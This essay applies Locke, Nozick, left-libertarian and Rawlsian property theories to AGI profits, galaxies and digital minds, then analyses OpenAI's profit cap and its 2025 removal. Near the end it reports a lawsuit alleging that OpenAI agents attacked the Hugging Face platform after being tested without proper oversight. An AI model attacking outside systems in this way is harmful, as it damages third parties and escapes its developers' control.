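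This theory supports developers' claims as long as they only build AI and sell its work. Locke counts the turf his servant cuts and the grass his horse eats as his own property, so he would presumably let a company own what its paid engineers build and what its machines then earn. Other people remain free to build AI too. Locke also makes an early version of the argument that innovators make everyone richer. He says that a farmer who gets as much from ten enclosed acres as from a hundred wild ones has, in effect, given ninety acres to mankind.

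The comparison with a horse may not hold for an AI that copies itself and trades on its own account. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that the law has traditionally assigned property by tracing it to something a person already owns or to the labour of whoever first took it, and that self-governing AI complicates both methods. If a company loses track of copies of its AI and they earn money on rented computers, it is hard to say whose labour produced the money.

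The stars are a bigger problem for Locke's rule, which he thought was safe because no man's labour could "subdue, or appropriate all" and no man could enjoy more than a small part. Self-copying probes could do that labour, and an owner who ran trillions of minds might find a use for every star. The only remaining limit would be the duty to leave enough for others. Claiming one galaxy out of 20 billion would easily leave enough, but claiming all of them would not. If everyone alive wants an equal share, the limit is about 2.4 galaxies each.

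Fencing off galaxies for later wouldn't help. Locke writes that if the crops on enclosed land rot, the land counts as waste and anyone else may take it. A star loses its energy to space whether or not anyone has claimed it, so the owner of a billion idle stars is in much the same position as the farmer with rotting crops. Locke does let people pile up gold, which doesn't spoil, because he thinks they accepted unequal fortunes when they agreed to use money. That argument supports a company that sells AI for dollars more than one that takes galaxies without trading with anybody.

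### Making nobody worse off

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, defends private property about as strictly as anyone, but he mocks the idea that you can own something by mixing your labour with it. He asks whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him its owner or just waste his juice, and whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the universe. A company that lands a 30-gram probe in a galaxy of 100 billion stars seems to have a similarly weak claim to own the galaxy.

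Nozick still thinks any adequate theory needs something like Locke's proviso, the condition that whoever takes something must leave enough for others. He chooses a weaker version because the strict one seems to rule out permanent ownership. Suppose land runs out and Zoe gets none. Yusuf, who took the last plot, left her with nothing, so he had no right to it. But then Xenia, who took the plot before his, left Yusuf none he could rightfully take, so she had no right to hers either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, back to the first. It also applies to galaxies, since only a finite number are within reach.

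Under the weaker version, you may take something unowned if losing the use of it leaves nobody worse off. Losing the chance to own it doesn't count, and neither does losing business to a competitor. If somebody would end up worse off, you may still take it, provided you compensate them.

The answer then depends on what we compare people's situation with. Nozick admits he hasn't settled this, though he thinks the standard is very low compared with modern wealth. If a company took all 20 billion galaxies within reach, it would apparently owe the rest of us nothing under the weaker version, because nobody uses those galaxies now. If we compare with an equal division instead, everyone else would have lost about 2.4 galaxies each.

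In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, the political philosopher Michael Otsuka (2006) thinks this makes the weaker version unfair. Following G. A. Cohen, he objects that a "first grabber" could take every opportunity to get richer and leave everyone else living no better than hunter-gatherers.

### Where a strict defender of property has to stop

Even Nozick sets limits that would matter to an AGI company. The owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge what he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the others dried up by accident. Nor may anyone buy all the drinkable water in the world, since nobody may seize it all, so even someone who buys everything fairly may not have the right to use it as he pleases. An AGI company would run into the same limits if it took over something people already live on, such as farmland or sunlight. It would clearly violate them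 if it surrounded the Sun with mirrors to power its probes and left the Earth in the dark.

Nozick is more lenient with inventors, and says a medical researcher who makes a cure from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because nobody is worse off than if he had never made it. By this reasoning, a developer could keep a superintelligence to itself even if the system could cure every disease. A blogger at Natural Rights Libertarian thinks the proviso overrides a misanthropic inventor's refusal to lend humanity his asteroid-destroying device. But the medical researcher example suggests that it doesn't, since people without the device are no worse off than if the inventor had never lived.

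Inventors' rights run out, however. Nozick says that a patent must not stop people who independently invent the same thing, and that it should last roughly as long as they would have taken to do so. The best open-weight AI model was recently 93 days behind the leader, which suggests that the exclusive right to a new AI technique should last months, compared with 20 years for an ordinary patent. It might need to last longer, because rivals learn from the leader's products and Nozick means the time they would have needed without them. Lehto (2026), in *A Point So Fundamental*, notes that people still dispute whether libertarian theory supports intellectual property at all.

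Nozick applies similar reasoning to someone who finds a useful substance in a remote place. As time passes, it becomes more likely that somebody else would have found it, and this may limit the finder's rights, for example by restricting who can inherit it. A company that reached the Andromeda galaxy one year before its rival, after a journey of at least 2.5 million years, would therefore have a weak case for keeping it forever.

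Nozick's general confidence in markets doesn't carry over to AGI either. He believed that free markets would never actually violate the proviso, but he was contrasting ordinary businesses with protection agencies, one of which can become a monopoly because it uses force. A company whose AI could overpower its rivals would belong with the protection agencies. Some of his arguments for private property also depend on there being many owners. He says that people with new ideas don't have to convince any one person or small group, and that unpopular people can find another employer. If one group of investors owned everything, everyone would have to convince that group.

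### Equal claims to what nobody made

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but deny that whoever arrives first can fully own part of the natural world. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka define natural resources as things without moral standing that nobody has transformed. They hold that everyone has some kind of equal claim to these resources.

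Vallentyne (2000), in *Left-libertarianism*, lists Thomas Paine and Henry George among the idea's early supporters. In *Agrarian Justice*, Paine argued that a landowner owns the improvements but owes the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself. He wanted to use the money to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), George proposed to tax away the rental value of land and leave what people built on it untaxed.

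Under Hillel Steiner's version, you may take any natural resource if you pay everyone an equal share of what the rights to it would fetch in a competitive market. If the rights to a group of stars would fetch $830 billion, a company that claimed them would owe each of 8.3 billion people $100.

This could go badly wrong if only one company had ships. Nobody else would have much use for the stars, so the company might get them for almost nothing. To prevent that, other people would need to be able to buy the rights and charge the company for access. A very low price for something so valuable would be a sign that the market wasn't competitive.

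The left-libertarian argument applies much less to AI profits. An AI system is something people have transformed, so under Steiner's rule its owner owes rent only for the land, minerals and energy it uses. Natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income today. If they accounted for the same share of an AI company's income, a company making $1 trillion a year would owe $50 billion, or about $6 per person worldwide. Sharing AI's income more widely than that would require a different argument.

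Otsuka sets a stricter condition, under which you may take natural resources only if everyone else can get a share that gives them an equally good chance of a good life. This means larger shares for people who can't work. He imagines an island where disabled people own the beaches and everyone else owns the farmland. The farmers pay for access to the beach with food, so nobody has to rely on charity or forced labour. If AI could outwork all of us, we would be in the position of the people who can't farm, and a share of the stars could give us something to trade, as the beaches do on the island. This fails if the AIs and their owners don't want what we have, and Otsuka admits that the island arrangement would also fail if the farmers didn't want to use the beach.

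He would also bar people from leaving natural resources to their heirs, so that each generation could start with equal shares. But if medicine let the first owners live for a billion years, later generations would have to wait that long for their shares. A designer who likes this rule should replace lifetime ownership with fixed-length leases.

### The case for the developers

Developers can make a much better case for keeping their income. Their investors risked a lot of money on a technology that might have failed, and nobody offered to share the losses. Their staff have rare skills. Their customers pay because they would rather have the AI than the money. If a billion people each pay $20 a month, the company takes in $240 billion a year without coercing anyone, and a government that confiscated the money would override all those choices.

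Developers who expected confiscation would also build less, which would hurt everyone. If an AGI developer kept about 2.2 percent of the value it created, as Nordhaus found for past innovators, the public would receive more than 40 times as much as the developer.

This argument strongly supports large rewards but gives little support for making them permanent. An investor who wants to earn 10 percent a year would pay only about $73 million today for $1 trillion in a hundred years. The prospect of owning a galaxy millions of years from now would therefore add little to the incentive to build data centres.

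The argument from skill looks weaker when we consider what would have happened without the company. The leading developers are only months apart, so if any one of them had never existed, its customers would probably have had similar AI a few months later. Those months may be worth a lot of money, but a company couldn't fairly take credit for everything AGI ever does just because it was slightly ahead. Luck also helps decide who comes first, and the philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people don't deserve the talents they were born with either.

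The public also paid for some of the groundwork, including the network that grew into the internet, which the American military funded. Developers can reply that governments let anyone use this research, and that companies pay taxes like everyone else. That reasonably answers a demand for repayment, but it doesn't show that a company made everything by itself.

### What developers owe for training data

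In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) give another reason to share the profits: generative AI gets value from training data that people produced over centuries. Locke noticed that a loaf of bread similarly depends on the people who tamed the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber, as well as on the ploughman and the baker. But somebody usually paid those workers, while AI companies have used a great deal of writing without paying for it or asking permission.

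A developer might answer that reading a book leaves the book as good as before, much as Locke says that a man who drinks from a river leaves a whole river for others. This is a good answer to someone who posted a recipe online ten years ago, but not to a journalist whose readers now ask the AI instead.

Nozick's tomato juice example also causes trouble for writers, because a model couldn't exist without human writing, but removing one author's work would make almost no difference to it. Training data is therefore a better reason for a public share than for individual royalties. If a company with $1 trillion in annual profits gave up a tenth of them, an equal division would give each living person about $12 a year. Most of the people who ever wrote anything valuable are dead, and if Otsuka's objection to inheritance applied to writing as well as land, their work would belong equally to everyone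 alive.

This claim may weaken as developers train more on AI-generated data. They could say that human authors contributed little to this data, though the AI that generated it learned from human writing.

### What developers owe for risk

If investors deserve a reward for risking money, people whose lives are put at risk should get something too. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the danger from superintelligence, in fairness she should also share the benefits if things go well.

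If building AGI carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and we value each life at only $1 million, the developer owes each person $10,000 for the risk alone. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to $83 trillion, or about 70 percent of a year's world output.

The developer could subtract the good its AI does people from what it owes them. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging for harms without crediting benefits could discourage useful experiments, so a free medicine worth $10,000 to the girl might cover what the developer owes her. But she never agreed to this exchange, and she might sensibly have refused it at any price. Paying her makes it less unfair to impose the risk, but it doesn't give the developer permission.

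Some leaders of AI developers accept the conclusion. Seger and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the benefits should go to as many people as possible, ideally to all of humanity.

### Choosing the rules before anyone wins

Rawls thought that what people are entitled to depends on the rules of their society, so we should first ask whether those rules are fair. To find fair rules, he imagined people choosing them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or place in society. He argued that these people would allow inequality only where it helps the people at the bottom as much as possible.

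Suppose there are three ways to organise an AGI economy. Under the first, developers keep everything and the poorest people get $1,000 a year. Under the second, heavy taxes slow growth somewhat, but the poorest get $40,000. Under the third, the government divides everything equally, hardly anyone builds AI, and everybody gets $15,000. Rawls would choose the heavy taxes, even though they leave some people far richer than others. If lower taxes led to so much more AI that the poorest got $60,000, he would choose the lower taxes.

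The veil of ignorance is partly real for AGI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody knows for sure who will build it, when or where, so most people would gain from an agreement that works like insurance. They think this applies to power as well as money. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling nobody's, including their own.

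The veil is getting thinner, though, because the girl in Azerbaijan can already be fairly sure she won't own the winning company, and the heads of the leading labs know they might. If a leading developer keeps saying it is too early to discuss sharing, that is a bad sign, because the developer will have much less reason to agree to share after it wins.

Nick Bostrom proposed something like an early agreement in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, his "common good principle" would let people build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", and only to serve moral aims most people share. One participant replied that everyone would support the principle until somebody got ahead.

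The principle also leaves open who should be in charge. A generous dictator could follow it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would still object to the dictator, because they think people are unfree whenever somebody has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By the same standard, a company that owned everything and gave each of us a comfortable income would still wrong us, since we would all depend on its choosing to keep paying.

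Some libertarians share this worry. A reviewer in the Mises Review argues that Otsuka's scheme could make self-ownership nearly worthless. The reviewer imagines a society in which everyone owns himself but one person owns everything beyond what people need to barely get by, and suggests that this person would have almost absolute command. The example fits an AGI company even better than it fits Otsuka's scheme.

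Unchecked power might also become harder to remove. In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), one contributor warns that early access to advanced AI could help dictators keep power, and that life extension could take away one of the main ways power changes hands, the death of powerful people.

### Whether a state or humanity could own it

A government that captured AGI's value would probably claim to hold it for its citizens. Nozick points out that collective owners also need a theory of property, to explain why the people who live in a place have rights over its minerals that people elsewhere lack. This is hard to explain even for an oilfield, and harder for another galaxy, where no country's people live. Locke lets communities settle their borders by agreement, but this binds only those who agreed, so a treaty that divided the galaxies between the United States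 and China would give neither country any rights against Bolivia.

Humanity as a whole has a better claim, because it leaves fewer people out. But saying that humanity owns the stars doesn't tell anyone what they may do with them. Vallentyne and colleagues describe several possible arrangements:

- Everyone may use natural resources, but nobody may take them as property.
- A majority must approve each use, or at least each taking.
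- Anyone may take resources if they pay everyone else an equal share of the value.
- Anyone may take resources if everyone has an equally valuable chance of a good life.

Requiring a majority of 8.3 billion people to approve each use would bring back Locke's worry about starving while we wait for permission. It would also give a lot of power to whoever counted the votes, so the republican objection applies to a world government as much as to a company.

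### What future people could claim

The people alive today are very few compared with everyone who might live later. If the galaxies within reach held ten billion people per star, and each person had an equal share of the stars, everyone alive today would together get less than one star, which is less than we already have.

It is hard to say what we owe to people who may never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about making people happy, not about creating happy people. If that were all of morality, we could divide every galaxy among ourselves as long as nobody else was ever born. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a strict version of this view would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people find hard to accept.

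Anyone who expects later generations to exist has a good reason not to grant permanent ownership now. Very little would be lost by waiting, since so few galaxies become unreachable each year.

### What digital minds could claim

Some future people may be computer programs. Shulman and Bostrom consider AI systems whose interests matter morally, perhaps because the systems are conscious. They suggest that two minds that work the same way and have the same experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

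Vallentyne and colleagues hold that every agent starts out owning itself. On this view, if an AI were an agent with full moral standing, its developer could not own it, just as a company cannot own its engineers, and the income from the AI's work would belong to the AI. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* recommends property and contract rights for AGIs on the economic grounds that these rights would speed up growth and make humans richer.

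Digital minds might also have very large claims on natural resources. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also copy themselves quickly. An equal basic income for every mind could then fall below what a human needs to survive, and if every mind had one vote, digital minds could soon control taxes and property law.

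The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for mixing up minds that each benefit more than a human does with minds that merely outnumber us. The difference matters for writing rules because a limit on copying would address the number of minds, but not a single mind that could make better use of a star than a million people could.

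Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans had the same abilities as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births or make parents put down a deposit. Someone who copied himself might have to share his vote with the copies. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, we could apply them to digital minds without treating those minds as inferior.

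Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Each living person would still get at least 12 million stars. They think ordinary people might consider this more than 90 percent as good as humans having everything. If utility is logarithmic in wealth and having everything would multiply present wealth by 10^20, the figure is about 80 percent.

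To make such a deal last, developers might design digital minds that want to protect human property. We would be uneasy about parents who engineered their children to be obedient, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give an AI some preferences. That reply might justify a modest share for humans who would otherwise have nothing. But it would be a bad sign if a company defended its ownership of billions of such minds on the grounds that none of them had complained.

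### What each view would allow

The views come closest to agreeing that no private owner may take over things people already depend on and use them as he pleases. They disagree most about distant galaxies. Nozick's weaker proviso might let one company take these for a while, but most of the other views would require the company to share them.

| View | Forbidden | Permitted | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
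| Locke | Taking so much that others can't have as good, or letting it go to waste | Owning an AI system you paid people to build, and its income | Leaving enough for everyone else |
| Nozick | Cornering something people need to live, by seizing it or buying it up | Any fortune from willing customers, and perhaps temporary rights to unused galaxies | Compensating anyone who loses the use of something and ends up worse off |
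| George and Steiner | Keeping the natural value of land, minerals or stars for yourself | Keeping the value that work adds | Sharing the natural value with everyone |
| Otsuka | Taking more than an equally good share, or leaving it to heirs | Getting richer than others by working or saving more | Larger shares for people who can't work |
| Rawls | Inequality that does nothing for the poorest | Large profits, if the poorest gain as much as possible | Fair rules for tax and property |
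| Bostrom's common good principle | Developing superintelligence for one group's benefit | A private developer, if everyone benefits | Benefits for all of humanity |
| Republicans | Unchecked power, however kindly its holder uses it | Unequal wealth that doesn't let anyone command others | Courts, voters or rivals that can overrule the owner |

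## Capping investors' returns, with OpenAI as the test case

Someone who thinks investors deserve a large but limited reward for their risk can write a profit cap into the contract. OpenAI adopted a cap in 2019 and gave it up in 2025, and its experience shows how such a cap works and how it can be removed.

### How the 2019 design worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) set out these terms for its capped-profit company:

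1. The nonprofit's board controls the company, whose first duty is to OpenAI's Charter.
2. Investors and employees sign agreements accepting that this duty comes first, even if it costs them their whole stake.
3. Each investor negotiates a cap in advance. In the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment.
4. Everything above the caps belongs to the nonprofit.
5. Only a minority of directors may have a financial stake in the company. Those who do can't vote when investors' interests may conflict with the mission, for example on payouts.

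Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $50 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $49 billion.

More generally, suppose investors put in a total of I with a cap of m times their money, and the company pays out P over its lifetime. If the company pays investors first, then

nonprofit's share = 1 − (m × I) / P,

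or zero if P is smaller than m × I. The table uses $1 billion of investment and a cap of 100, so investors can take out at most $100 billion. It leaves out employees, whose returns OpenAI also capped.

| Total profit paid out | Investors get | Nonprofit gets | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
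| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $9.9 trillion | 99% |

To reach a hundredfold return, an investment has to grow by 58 percent a year for ten years, or by 26 percent a year for twenty. Very few do, so the cap would cost investors nothing if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company. OpenAI meant the cap for the kind of success Altman described in his light cone remark. If it succeeded, OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

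The actual payment terms were more complicated. The Decoder reports that Microsoft, which invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards, had a claim to roughly 49 percent of OpenAI's profits. The nonprofit might have received some money before every investor had reached a cap, depending on who was entitled to the rest of the profits.

### How a cap changes the appetite for risk

Fairness is the usual argument for a cap, but a cap can also make investors more careful. Suppose a company can either release its AI slowly and earn investors 50 times their money for certain, or race ahead with a 10 percent chance of earning them 1,000 times their money and a 90 percent chance of losing everything. Without a cap, racing returns 100 times their money on average, twice as much as going slowly. With a cap of 100 times their money, racing returns 10 times on average and going slowly still returns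 50, so investors who care only about money should want the company to go slowly.

The nonprofit has the opposite incentive, because it gets little or nothing until investors reach their caps. Say the caps add up to $1 trillion, and the company can choose between $1 trillion for certain and a 10 percent chance of $5 trillion. The nonprofit would get nothing from the safe choice and an average of $400 billion from the gamble. If it owned 26 percent of the company in ordinary shares instead, the safe choice would bring it $260 billion and the gamble an average of $130 billion.

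OpenAI's nonprofit has a legal duty to pursue its mission but no duty to maximize its wealth, so its directors could have turned down such a gamble. Still, anyone designing a cap that gives all the extreme gains to a charity should worry that the charity's directors might judge their success by how much money it has.

### What is known about the later caps

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, but its public descriptions of the structure give no figures for them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the limit as 100 times for investors in general, which goes further than OpenAI's announcement.

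The caps for later investors matter far more than the first cap, because later investors put in much more money. Microsoft's $13 billion could have earned $1.3 trillion with a cap of 100 times the investment, or $130 billion with a cap of 10 times. Without knowing the later caps, outsiders can't work out how successful OpenAI would have had to be before most of its profits went to the nonprofit.

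People disagree about when the caps ended. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in court that a $10 billion investment by Microsoft in 2023 had removed them, according to the Daily Journal. But in May 2023 Altman told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees. Two years later, *Not for Private Gain*, the open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, still treated the caps as in force.

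### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The corporation would run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would receive shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began a review that October.

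OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise money. In a court filing, it said that every significant competitor could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. Its latest investors had also insisted on terms that let some of them withhold promised money or take their investment back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI also complained that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

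*Not for Private Gain* answered in April 2025 that OpenAI had chosen this structure precisely so that investors' interests would come second. It accepted that the structure had competitive disadvantages. It added that investors' dislike of unfamiliar profit caps might justify changing the caps, but that this dislike didn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up control.

The signatories' legal argument was about who could sue. The nonprofit's directors owe the public a duty that an attorney general can enforce. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they have an obvious reason to want more profit. The signatories argued that no price could make up for this. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

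They asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control, keep the profit cap, and ensure that any AGI would belong to the nonprofit or a similar body. They wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, and a majority of directors with no personal interest in the company. They also made the especially useful request that the attorneys general obtain OpenAI's internal estimates of the value of profits above the cap.

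### How control survived and the cap did not

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, which was the safeguard critics had fought hardest to keep. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. But OpenAI would still replace its capped interests with ordinary shares, removing the limit on investors' gains. Altman defended this change on the grounds that many companies were now competing to build AGI.

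OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to get more shares later. It gets them only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets.

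OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" without giving a number, but the Foundation's tax filing helps estimate it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation had $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. If those rights are the warrant, it must cover at least 5 percent of the company, because a right to buy a share can't be worth more than the share itself.

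### What the attorneys general got in return

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the change, sets out what the state wanted in return for not objecting:

- Through special "Class N" shares, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
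- A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, or a significant cut in its Class N rights.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

None of its terms limits investors' profits. However, Bonta made his consent conditional on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit, and Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal for Delaware.

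*Not for Private Gain* listed six safeguards and what the 2024 plan would do to each. The last column of this table adds what the October 2025 terms did to them.

| Safeguard | Under the 2024 plan, according to the letter | Under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | For the company's board, only on safety and security |
| Attorneys general can enforce leaders' duty to the public | No | Yes for the Foundation's board, and California can enforce its agreement |
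| Investors' profits have a cap | Reportedly no | No |
| Most directors are independent | Unknown | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not by default | No promise of ownership, but free access to models and research |
| OpenAI will stop competing and help a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Unknown | The company must publish the Charter, which contains this promise |

On paper, this is much better for the public than the 2024 plan, but critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

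The two boards also have nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline. The Foundation could overrule the company's board only if at least four of the nine directors who sit on both boards voted to do so.

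The agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up its Class N shares. An attorney general would normally get three weeks' notice, but the agreement doesn't explicitly grant a veto, so an attorney general who objected would presumably have to persuade a court to block the move.

### Musk's lawsuit

In Elon Musk's lawsuit, a court could have decided whether OpenAI was free to abandon its original structure. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused its leaders of betraying a charitable trust. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that if he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

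Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

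Musk had argued that the breach was complete only when the caps disappeared, which he dated to 2023. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. The dispute shows how hard it is for a donor to protect a structure that changes gradually, because a donor who sues at the first change may be unable to prove harm, and waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline to sue.

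### Where things stand in late 2026

Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts OpenAI's value at two and a half times what it was at the time of the October 2025 deal. At that price, a 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion, though the Foundation's percentage falls whenever OpenAI issues shares to new investors. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has also discussed giving the US government 5 percent, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

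The Foundation is already the largest American charity by assets, but it has given away very little. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. By then it had owned its shares for only two months, and it has to sell shares before it can spend their value. Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no date for spending it.

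Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake in OpenAI and still choose the board through its Class N shares. They present this as a risk to investors, but it might be good for safety. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $32 billion with a 26 percent stake, but nothing if it had already sold its shares.

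California also went back to court in November, when Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The case rests on consumer protection and nuisance law and does not concern the cap. But if Bonta is right, a nonprofit with full authority over safety failed to prevent a serious accident within nine months of the deal.

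### What the nonprofit gave up

The later caps are secret, so any comparison of the old and new structures needs an assumed total for them. The table uses $1 trillion as the most that investors and employees together could have received before the nonprofit got anything. It treats the company's eventual value as everything it will ever pay out, and ignores the effect of new shares. The last column uses a guess that the warrant covers 10 percent of the company.

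| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's take with the cap | With 26% of the shares | With 26% and the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $6.7 trillion |
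| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion | $35.5 trillion |

If the caps total C, the old structure is better for the nonprofit once the company's value passes C / 0.74. With the $1 trillion total used here, that threshold is about $1.35 trillion, only a little above OpenAI's latest reported valuation. It would be about $270 billion if the caps totaled $200 billion, and about $6.8 trillion if they totaled $5 trillion.

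The table can't settle whether the October 2025 deal was fair, because nobody knew then how much OpenAI would eventually be worth. Two people could agree that it was worth $500 billion and still disagree about what the nonprofit should get:

- One expects it to end up worth either $250 billion or $750 billion, with equal chances. The caps would never come into play, so the nonprofit's old claim was worthless, and $130 billion in shares was a gift.
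- The other sees a 98 percent chance of $100 billion and a 2 percent chance of $20 trillion. The old claim was then worth 2 percent of $19 trillion, or $380 billion, which is about three quarters of the company.

This is the main reason critics think the nonprofit got a bad deal. Mowshowitz writes that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's profits, and Transformer reports his view that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the shares. On the second set of odds, the Foundation would need about 89 percent of the company to break even in the $20 trillion case, and a warrant covering 10 percent would fall far short.

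Investors' behaviour partly supports the critics. Investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on removing the caps, which suggests they thought their returns might reach them. But they may also have disliked the paperwork, and individually negotiated caps would have been awkward on a stock exchange, where shares of the same kind have to be interchangeable.

### Weighing OpenAI's case

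OpenAI's strongest argument is that it needs capital. A nonprofit gains little from keeping 99 percent of the value if the company creates none, and a developer that can't raise money will fall behind rivals that promise the public even less. SoftBank's approval of a $22.5 billion investment depended on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI might have found other investors, but probably not on equally good terms.

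The new structure also gives the nonprofit money sooner. Taylor stresses that it can now get major funding before AGI arrives, when the money could support AI safety work. Under the cap, it might have had to wait until the company had earned more than almost any other in history.

Courts might also fail to enforce any owner's claim after AGI. In the example with a 2 percent chance of $20 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim would still be worth more than 26 percent of the shares unless the owners had less than about a 9 percent chance of being paid in that outcome. Doubts about enforcement therefore support OpenAI's position only if they are severe.

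These arguments support loosening the cap more than abolishing it. OpenAI could have offered new investors a higher multiple, or given the nonprofit a basic stake in ordinary shares along with most of the gains above some very high value. The warrant gives the Foundation a small part of such gains. If it covers a tenth of the shares, the Foundation gets a tenth of the rise in value above the tenfold mark, whereas a complete cap at that level would have given it the whole rise.

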